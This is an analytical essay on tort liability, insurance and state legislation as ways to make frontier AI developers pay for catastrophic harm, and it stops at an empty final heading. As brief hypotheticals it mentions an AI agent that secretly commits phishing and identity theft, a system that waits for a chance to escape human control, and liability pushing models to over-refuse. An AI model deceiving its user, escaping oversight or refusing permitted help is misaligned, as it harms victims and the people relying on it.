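# Whether liability and insurance can make AI developers bear the cost of catastrophic harm

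## How making developers pay is meant to make AI safer

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people who have suffered harm sue whoever wrongfully caused it, whether or not the two sides had a contract. Typical cases involve car crashes, medical malpractice and defective products. Its obvious purpose is to compensate victims, but economists have long been at least as interested in how it prevents harm, because people who expect to pay for harm take more care to avoid causing it.

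Optimists about AI risk apply this idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that a developer that expects to pay for all the harm its systems cause will invest the right amount in safety without the government telling it how. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has defended this claim at length, said in a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that governments do not know which steps would make an advanced system safe, and that even the leading companies do not really know. But the companies have most of the expertise, he argued, so they are the ones who need a reason to find out.

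Liability is meant to correct an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. Suppose a company sells access to a model, and the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The patients had no part in the sale, and the price did not account for the danger to them. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers collect most of the benefits of more capable AI while third parties bear most of the risk. Internalizing the cost means making the party that causes it bear it, so that this party considers the cost when deciding what to build and release.

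### One precaution, with and without liability

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss to outsiders (the figures are invented). A precaution, perhaps some months of further testing and tighter safeguards, would cost $50 million and cut the chance to 1%. That reduces the expected loss by $100 million, twice what the precaution costs.

A developer that must pay for the loss buys the precaution, because spending $50 million cuts its expected bill from $200 million to $100 million. If it didn't have to pay for the loss, the precaution would only add to its costs, though the developer might still buy it out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

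By the same arithmetic, the developer stops adding safety measures when the next one costs more than the expected harm it prevents. If another $50 million would cut the chance from 1% to 0.7%, the expected saving is only $30 million, and even a developer that bears the whole loss will decline. The "right amount of safety" in this sense therefore leaves some risk. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey by a Harvard scholar of law and economics, gives the general form. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if the accident happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. An injurer who always pays for the harm bears that whole sum, so the level of care that is cheapest for the injurer is also best for society.

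### Negligence, strict liability and damages

Courts have two main rules for deciding who pays. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Shavell notes that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts apply strict liability mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives keeping a pet tiger as another example and argues that frontier AI belongs in the same class.

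Both rules can get the developer to buy the precaution. If a court would regard it as part of reasonable care, the developer's expected costs are as follows.

| Rule | Skips the precaution | Buys the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $50 million |
| Negligence | $200 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | $200 million | $150 million |

Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the risk that remains after a developer has taken care. A careful developer still has a 1% chance of causing the loss, and under negligence the victims bear that $100 million of expected harm. This affects whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release is worth $120 million, all of which goes to the developer. Under negligence, the developer would gain $70 million after paying for precautions, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect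 to lose $30 million and would hold the model back, which is the better outcome once the victims' losses are counted. Shavell calls how much people engage in an activity the "activity level". Negligence can make people drive more carefully, for example, but does little to reduce how much they drive.

The two rules also require courts to know different things. Under strict liability, judges and juries need to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, they must also determine what reasonable care would have been and what the defendant actually did, and the standard leaves out any precaution they cannot observe. Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drinking, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or needed to make the trip. Weil expects that courts will similarly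 not scrutinize the decision to train and release a poorly understood AI system.

Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter, and in the United States a plaintiff generally has to show malice or recklessness to get them. Shavell thinks punitive damages are generally harmful, because a defendant who expects to pay more than the harm will take too much care or give up worthwhile activities. His main exception is for injurers who sometimes escape liability. If victims succeed in only one case out of four, damages of four times the harm make the expected payment equal to the harm. Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after near-misses, incidents that did limited harm but could have gone far worse, relies on related reasoning.

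### What insurance does to care

Insurers pay for tort liability more often than defendants do. In the United States in 1990, insurers made about 93% of all tort liability payments, according to earlier figures cited in Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000). Any account of how liability affects behavior therefore has to take insurance into account.

A company with a liability policy pays the insurer a premium, usually each year. When someone wins a judgment against the company, it pays the first part of the loss, called the retention, and the insurer pays the rest, up to a ceiling called the limit. With a retention of $50 million and $500 million of cover above it, a $300 million judgment costs the company $50 million and the insurer $250 million. If the judgment is $10 billion, the insurer pays $500 million and the company owes the other $9.5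 billion. Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one very large claim does not bankrupt any one of them. The market's capacity for a given kind of risk is the total loss that insurers and reinsurers are willing to cover.

The trouble with liability insurance is moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay. People once took this seriously enough to oppose such insurance altogether. Shavell quotes the legal scholar André Tunc, who wrote that at the start of the nineteenth century people would have thought it immoral. The Soviet Union banned it outright.

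In his analysis, whether the worry is justified depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the developer in the example is fully insured. If the insurer can observe the precaution and prices accordingly, the fair premium is $200 million without it and $100 million with it. The developer then spends $50 million to save $100 million, as it would have done uninsured. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium is the same either way, and the developer gains nothing by spending the $50 million.

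Partial cover restores some of the incentive to take care. In Shavell's example, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Someone with full cover would skip the precaution and pay a $10,000 premium. Someone who insures only $60,000 keeps $40,000 at risk, so they take the precaution because it saves them an expected $1,200 (3% of $40,000). The insurer can then sell the smaller policy for $4,200 (7% of $60,000) without checking that the buyer took the precaution. The buyer may well prefer this policy to full cover.

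Making the developer keep part of the loss works less well when losses are rare and enormous. If a precaution lowers the probability of a loss by one percentage point, spending $50 million on it is worthwhile only if the developer would bear more than $5 billion of that loss itself. Few companies that want insurance would want to keep that much of the risk. For catastrophes, then, the developer's incentive to take precautions depends heavily on the insurer's ability to find out what the developer is doing.

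Insurers can check how carefully a developer manages risk and act on what they find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists individual pricing, monitoring, cover conditional on stated practices, and refusal to pay when the policyholder has broken the terms. An insurer might decline to cover a model until outside testers have examined it, or end cover if the developer drops a promised safeguard. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules on the activity they insure. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, calls the result a net regulatory effect when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Critics agree that this sometimes happens, but point to insurers who underpriced risk to win market share or encouraged superficial compliance.

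### How large a harm

Two American statutes set a threshold for "catastrophic" harm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law in an archive of AI legislation, sets it at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

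The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same threshold. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The version she signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more people, which is why older accounts give that figure.

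Both statutes require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but neither makes them pay for the harm a catastrophe causes. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The precaution in the example costs fifty times California's maximum. New York's law gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights, so anyone who wants a developer to pay for the harm itself has to rely on ordinary tort law.

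Catastrophic harms range from a billion dollars in losses to human extinction, and liability works very differently depending on their size. A firm can pay for the smallest from its own assets, though the limit varies, since a loss that would bankrupt a start-up may only mean a bad quarter for a technology giant. Victims of larger harms can recover their losses only if insurers or the state put up money, and no one can pay for the largest. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that insurance policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. That is about 1,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that US agencies use when they weigh regulations (tort awards run somewhat lower). A million deaths would come to $10 trillion. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no court could collect the award and no insurer could cover it. He acknowledges that nobody knows exactly where that line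 falls, and his own academic article had put it at $1 trillion, a hundred times the $10 billion he gave AXRP.

### What has to be true

Shavell's proof that liability produces the right amount of care rests on explicit, idealized assumptions: victims always sue, courts always hold the injurer liable, the injurer has the money to pay, and insurers charge fair premiums. For a frontier developer and a catastrophic loss, the claim depends on five conditions, stated here for the running example under strict liability.

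1. **A solvent defendant.** A developer that can pay no more than $4 billion saves only $40 million by taking the $50 million precaution, and skips it. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof.
2. **A plaintiff who can win.** Someone has to trace the harm to the model and prove whatever the rule requires. If victims would succeed only four times in ten, the developer's saving again shrinks to $40 million.
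3. **A court that functions.** Extinction leaves nobody to sue, and a lesser disaster could still be disruptive enough to stop the legal system from working.
4. **A firm that responds to remote costs.** On paper a 2% chance of losing $10 billion is a cost of $200 million today. Founders who are sure their system is safe, or who fear losing a race to a rival, may treat it as nothing. Trout counts overconfidence and competition among the forces that distort care, along with the hope of a government rescue.
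5. **Insurers able to price the risk.** They have to estimate the chance of a kind of loss that may never have happened, and see whether a given precaution changes it.

Two partial shortfalls in liability can together remove a developer's incentive to buy a precaution, even when neither would do so alone. A developer that could pay only 70% of the loss, and would lose in court only 70% of the time, saves $49 million from the precaution, slightly less than the precaution costs.

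Most of the disagreement about AI liability, and most of the evidence, concerns these conditions and how far changes in the law could repair them. Weil thinks existing tort law falls short, but that courts and legislatures can fix it enough to make it central to AI policy. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung expect less of tort law and would use it mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replied to them in the online magazine Lawfare.

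## The case for tort law as the main safeguard

In that reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability should be the main means of governing frontier AI, with other policies filling the gaps. He still presented liability as central in a February 2026 talk, which Harvard Law School announced in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

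On AXRP, Weil illustrates the externality he wants to correct with a company that has a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company expects to gain $50 billion. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss from the end of the world is only $1 million, so it goes ahead. But eight billion deaths, at $10 million per life, come to $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The expected loss to the world is therefore larger than the company's expected gain, even without counting future generations. Weil wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world and would bear the whole loss themselves.

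A regulator could forbid the release, but to do that well it would need to know how large the risk is and what would reduce it. Weil thinks the companies are better placed to find out. A developer that will pay for any harm that results has a reason to look for new safety measures, or to wait six months for better interpretability tools (methods of working out what is happening inside a model).

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) also argues that liability copes better than regulation with experts' enormous disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Legislators have to settle on some view of the danger before they can write rules, and the costs of those rules start at once. Courts can wait, because they assign costs after someone has been hurt. But the same disagreement weakens liability, which deters a company only in proportion to the risk its managers believe in. Weil accepts this,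 and gave AXRP the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not believe in existential risk. Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, which would bring in a more cautious party.

### Where negligence stops

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the injury. Suppose OpenAI does all the standard testing before it releases a model, and someone then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. OpenAI would have done what careful developers currently do, and the victims could not name a precaution it should have added.

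Weil expects little more from product liability, though lawyers often describe it as strict. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a product that departs from the manufacturer's own specification, which for a model would mean something like releasing the wrong file. Weil is worried about dangers in the design, for which the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The plaintiff can't do that if nobody knows how to build a safe system.

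The gap in liability is widest when a system does wrong on its own initiative. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities. It hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to prove that the developer was at fault. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. It would make the developer liable for conduct that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

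Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the three authors Weil was answering, disagrees with Weil about negligence. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a recent manuscript in which Weil writes that negligence "has no purchase" on emergent behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite such a risk can itself be careless. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

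Neither piece of evidence weakens Weil's argument much. A drug too harmful for anyone to use is an extreme case, and a model with millions of satisfied users will not resemble it. Defendants who point to their precautions also steer the court toward the narrow question that Weil expects it to ask. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it responded to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide by citing the tests its model had passed before release. Ramakrishnan does show that a court is free to treat a release as negligent, but his disagreement with Weil is more about how often courts will do so than about what the law allows.

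### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Strict liability would spare the plaintiff this argument. American law already offers a route to it through the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting. Courts take the test from the Restatements of Torts, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which are not binding but carry great weight. Under the Third Restatement (2010), the activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors take reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". A judge would decide whether frontier AI qualifies, because this is a question of law.

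Foreseeability is the easiest part of a claim to prove. In 2023 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and California and New York have since passed laws that name several catastrophic scenarios. But the more a plaintiff stresses that nobody could have predicted what the model did, the harder it becomes to argue that the particular harm was foreseeable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts adopt a broad concept of foreseeability when they trace an AI harm to its cause, which would help plaintiffs make that argument.

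Whether the risk is "highly significant" depends on whom the judge believes. Catastrophic AI harm has no record comparable to blasting's long history of accidents, so the plaintiff has to rely on how bad the harm would be and on experts who disagree about how likely it is. The older Restatement (Second) of 1977 is a little more favorable to plaintiffs. Its list of factors, quoted in Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, counts the degree of risk and the likely size of the harm separately, so a rare but enormous harm favors the plaintiff on at least one of them. But judges who follow it also weigh the activity's value to the community, and AI developers would have many arguments on that point.

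The danger must also remain when everyone takes reasonable care. To show that it does, Henson's law review article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) relies on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do. That argument fits a model that goes wrong by itself much better than it fits misuse, because the test assumes that all actors take reasonable care, and a terrorist building a bioweapon does not. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things. In a 1985 gun case, for example, an Oregon court required the danger to come from the activity itself, not from improper use. Weil distinguishes AI from guns because developers can build safeguards against misuse, while nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder. This is a good reason to give developers an incentive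 to build them, but it weakens the case for applying the doctrine, because the more safeguards can achieve, the less danger remains once a developer has taken care.

Weil currently has the stronger argument on common usage, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, together spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Ramakrishnan expects that argument to weaken as dangerous capabilities spread. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. A plaintiff could answer that frontier training remains rare however many people use the resulting models. Common usage rules out strict liability under the Third Restatement, while under the Second it is one factor among six. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*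 (2018), Shavell argues that dangerousness alone should decide whether strict liability applies, because requiring an activity to be uncommon exempts every common dangerous activity.

A plaintiff has a respectable argument if a system escapes control, but a poor one if someone misuses it. Weil told AXRP that treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous would be a modest extension of existing law, but that courts are unlikely to see any software development this way unless they are persuaded of the risk.

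Legislatures can impose strict liability without relying on the test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarizes its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including when they are misused. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. The high thresholds exclude ordinary chatbot cases, but they also exclude the near-misses that Weil's argument depends on. An incident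 that killed ten people would be handled under negligence and the other existing claims.

Ramakrishnan raises an objection to strict liability that applies especially to a rule confined to catastrophes. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might convince a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy. Strict liability therefore needs other measures alongside it for the largest harms, which is why Weil's framework also includes punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

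### Liability against taxes, licenses and rules

The textbook remedy for an externality is a tax, and Weil used to advocate one on carbon. He thinks AI differs from carbon in two ways. First, every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can tax emissions by the ton. Two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers alike. Second, the victim of an AI system can often find out which system caused the harm, while a flood victim cannot trace the damage to one driver's exhaust. Weil calls liability a "misalignment tax", meaning a charge on systems that do not behave as people intended, and hopes it will exceed the cost of making them behave as intended. His argument assumes that victims can trace the harm, which is more plausible for a rogue trading agent than for a pathogen that someone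 designed with a chatbot's help.

Under licensing, a regulator has to approve or refuse each model while experts still disagree about the risk, and once a developer has approval, it has little reason to reduce the risk further. Weil would prefer that the licensing body set the amount of insurance each model needs and let the developer release the model if an insurer will sell that coverage at a price the developer can afford.

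Detailed safety rules have a similar weakness, in his view, because companies do what the rules require and no more. Some rules will be too strict and others too lax, and the clearly worthwhile ones mostly require things a liable developer would do anyway. He would accept such rules, and his main condition is that any statute creating them include a savings clause, a provision that stops judges from reading the rules as a replacement for tort claims.

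Weil also argues that juries are better placed than regulators because they decide after a particular system has failed and people have learned from the failure. This does make them better placed to set the award. But the developer, like a regulator, has to choose precautions before the failure, so the jury's hindsight improves that choice only if the developer can predict what the jury will conclude.

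Those who would use tort law only to fill gaps worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and that the law would develop too slowly. Weil replies that developers who bear their own risks will hold back only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that rules would slow them down more for the same gain in safety. He largely agrees about the law's speed. Developers change their behavior when they expect to have to pay, and a statute can create that expectation before anyone has been hurt, whereas courts have to wait for cases. He adds that supporting liability does not mean leaving the job to judges. His argument therefore gives little support to optimists who expect today's lawsuits to keep developers careful, because he is defending a system that legislatures would mostly have to build.

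### What Weil concedes

A developer can add to the danger without causing any harm that a court could trace to it. Suppose Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn enough from them to approach the frontier, OpenAI hurries in response, and its rushed system hurts people. Weil, who gives this example, says that nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable. OpenAI would still have to pay, which gives it a reason not to rush, so the gap weakens the case for tort law only moderately as long as victims can sue every serious competitor. It weakens the case much more if they can't. A foreign developer may own nothing that an American court can reach, and strict rules in one country may push development into another. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but grants that one between the United States and China may not be feasible.

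Weil's concession about warnings is a bigger problem for his case. His scheme reaches uninsurable catastrophes only through punitive damages for near-misses, so it works only if developers expect near-misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near-misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near-misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to ten times that loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, these limits are $10 trillion (about a million deaths) and $100 billion (about 10,000 deaths). Developers might also fix the faults that lead to lawsuits but not the ones that lead to catastrophes.

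Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but he told AXRP that he does not know how likely different kinds of harm are, or whether some would come without near-misses. He also describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might give no warning. So for the worst outcomes, the case for liability as the main safeguard depends on whether there would be warnings, which nobody knows. Weil generally prefers liability to having a regulator approve models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, but he would consider such approval if warnings turn out to be unlikely.

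Developers also don't capture the full value of the good they do. Safety research is the clearest example, because one company's discovery also helps its rivals, and Weil accepts that companies will do too little of it even if they are liable for harm. Prizes and subsidies can address that without weakening liability. He gives the same answer for the wider benefits of AI, but Ramakrishnan has a good reply. A general subsidy would not affect how a model answers a question about the safe dose of a common medicine. If the developer pays whenever the answer contributes to harm, and gains almost nothing when it helps, it will train the model to refuse too often. This is a strong objection to strict liability for every harm that AI causes, but a weaker one to a rule limited to catastrophes, since questions about doses will rarely lead to one. Hacking ability is the hard case, because defenders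 can use it to find and fix flaws, and attackers can use it to find and exploit them.

Tort liability mostly doesn't constrain governments, because sovereign immunity generally shields them from lawsuits and officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. If a state nationalized the leading developers, liability would lose most of its effect, though Weil points out that most forms of regulation would too.

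## The case for giving liability a smaller role

Two groups would give liability a smaller role than Weil would. One thinks lawsuits are too slow and too weak to keep frontier developers careful, and wants regulation to come first. The other thinks the threat of lawsuits is too open-ended, and would shield developers from some liability if they let outsiders verify that their models are safe.

### Rules first, lawsuits in the gaps

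In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) set out the gap-filling view that Weil was answering. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but the United States had almost no regulation of frontier AI when they wrote. They would keep tort law to support regulation once it existed.

One complaint from Van der Merwe and colleagues is that courts develop law slowly. Courts have to wait for cases, and most viable claims settle before judgment and so create no new law. Those that don't settle can take years, sometimes decades. By then the developer will have replaced the model several times, and the ruling will concern a system nobody uses. Van der Merwe and colleagues grant that slowness has one useful effect, since companies dread long litigation and may take care to avoid it.

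They also doubt that judges and juries can tell whether a developer took reasonable care. Courts normally rely on expert witnesses for technical questions, but many of the leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. This is a real difficulty, though a regulator would have to hire from the same small pool. The three authors expect regulators to know much less than the companies, and count this as one reason to keep tort law even after regulation arrives.

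Their best argument is that the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. Suppose the developer in the running example believes its model has a 0.2% chance of causing the $10 billion loss, when the true figure is 2%. If the precaution would halve that chance, the developer expects it to save $10 million. The precaution costs $50 million, so the developer declines, even though it would have to pay for the whole loss. A rule that requires the precaution binds this developer as much as its more worried rivals. Weil's answer is to make such a company convince an insurer.

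Negligence liability can even discourage a developer from looking for danger. If its staff find that a model can help someone make a pathogen, a plaintiff may later use the test results against it. A developer that never ran the test has less evidence to disclose. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, or let them cite that work as evidence of care. Strict liability would also remove this reason to avoid testing.

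Some harms give no one a strong legal claim. Election interference, for example, may damage a whole society without injuring any particular person in a way that a court would compensate. A regulator can still order precautions against it.

Arnold reaches a similar conclusion in a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. Arnold worries that courts may regard harm from an unexpected capability as unforeseeable and award victims nothing. The statement therefore calls on Congress to set minimum standards for identifying dangerous capabilities and preventing misuse, and to let a qualified agency update them.

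Lawsuits are still useful alongside regulation. Lobbyists find one agency easier to influence than courts in 50 states, and a company that breaks a rule has more to lose if it faces damages as well as a fine. Courts also treat breaking a safety rule as strong, sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence. Compliance is evidence of care, but a developer that follows every rule can still lose if it ignores a precaution its rivals all take.

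### What the new state laws give a plaintiff

The gap is smaller than it was in 2024. California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks that explain how they evaluate catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that developers there must also publish system cards, which describe the capabilities and risks of particular models. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

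These laws mostly produce documents, which negligence plaintiffs tend to lack. If a developer's framework promises a particular test before every major release and the developer skips it, the plaintiff no longer has to work out what a careful company would have done, because the developer has already written it down. An auditor's warning could show that managers knew about a weakness. A report of one incident would make it hard for the developer to argue that a second was unforeseeable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) therefore disputes the common view that nobody can enforce voluntary safety commitments.

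The same paper argues, from experience in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that good records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that records will help plaintiffs. Both can be right, because records support a company's defence if it behaved well and the plaintiffs' case if it didn't. A company has to decide whether to keep records before it knows which side they will help, which is a good reason to make them compulsory.

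These documents may be of limited use to plaintiffs. Developers write their own frameworks, so a company worried about lawsuits can promise less. Incident reports go to the government, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says existing state law exempts these reports from public-records requests. Victims may therefore have to sue and defeat any early motions to dismiss before they can demand the report that would support their case.

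### Protection in exchange for verification

The other group's first concern is that liability hinders useful work. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that America's innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits. Its examples include COVID vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a milder position in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which seeks to protect people without hampering innovation or stifling competition.

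Ball's list helps developers less than it appears to. Vaccine makers need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell, and launch companies need a federal license. In both cases the government limited lawsuits but kept strong control over safety by other means. It had no such control over social media, which van der Merwe and colleagues cite as a warning. Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, may have helped the internet grow, but they think it may also have prevented proper governance of social media. They think a similarly unconditional shield for frontier AI would be unwise.

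In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggests that the government license private bodies to write safety standards and check developers against them. Participation would be voluntary. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, but would lose this protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. The government could also withdraw the license of a private body that overlooked violations.

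State legislators have since taken up versions of the idea, usually calling the private bodies independent verification organizations. The versions differ mainly in what a developer gets for being verified. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, originally offered certified developers a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Ohio's HB 628 would create a presumption against liability that plaintiffs would find hard to rebut. Under Connecticut's Public Act 26-100, verification is only evidence that a jury may consider alongside everything else.

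The obvious objection is that a developer has no reason to do more once it has passed verification. Suppose the standard requires the $50 million precaution, which leaves a 1% chance of the $10 billion loss. Another measure, outside the standard, would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 0.6%, reducing the expected harm by $40 million. The table assumes that victims would always win against an unverified developer, and the other chances of success are invented.

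| What verification gives the developer | Victims still win | Developer's expected saving | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always | $40 million | Yes |
| Evidentiary weight | 3 times in 4 | $30 million | Yes |
| A strong presumption | 1 time in 10 | $4 million | No |
| Complete protection | Never | $0 | No |

Van der Merwe and colleagues add that shields of this kind could keep the industry's safety practices from improving while the science is still at an early stage. A standard written today would reward today's methods, so developers would have less reason to look for better ones.

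Supporters can reply that a private body can revise the standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and that a developer must keep up with the revisions to renew its certificate. They can also point out that the table makes existing law look better than it is. Under negligence, even without a safe harbor, a developer saves nothing by taking more care than courts consider reasonable. So a safe harbor gives up a lot compared with the strict liability Weil wants, but rather less compared with existing law.

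This reply is persuasive only if the verifiers are strict, and developers will choose which verifier to pay. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Ball's proposal to revoke the licenses of lax verifiers would help too, but the government might discover the laxity only after a disaster. While nobody knows how good the verifiers are, it is safer to treat certificates as evidence, as in Connecticut, because a jury can discount one issued by a careless verifier, though this approach also gives developers much less reason to volunteer for verification.

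### What the developers want

Anthropic has rejected the stronger versions of this bargain. Its June 2026 framework would require large developers to publish risk reports, hire independent evaluators and answer to a government agency, but complying would not give them "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. That wording rules out both complete protection and the presumption in Ohio's bill, but not Connecticut's approach.

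Anthropic's lobbying made some safety advocates doubt how much the company would concede. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that critics said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised revisions.

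However, the draft seems to have kept the June position on liability. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft preserved state common law (law made by judges) on liability and that its risk threshold did not absolve companies of liability. His statement is reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz still found the draft unacceptable, mainly because it would override state laws without a strong enough federal standard in return.

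At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei also says that compliance should not shield AI companies from liability, and that regulation and product liability should work together.

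This position is consistent but limited. Anthropic is declining a new protection and accepting the lawsuits it already faces, which falls short of endorsing strict liability.

OpenAI has been more interested in protection from liability. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, it proposed that companies receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on frontier models, in return for working voluntarily with the federal government on security. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety and transparency reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. It would give developers the protection Ball proposes without his main condition, that someone check their work. Hours after Amodei's essay on controlling AI,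 OpenAI's leaders published their own. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh notes that it names no government role and no means of enforcement.

### Congress and the states

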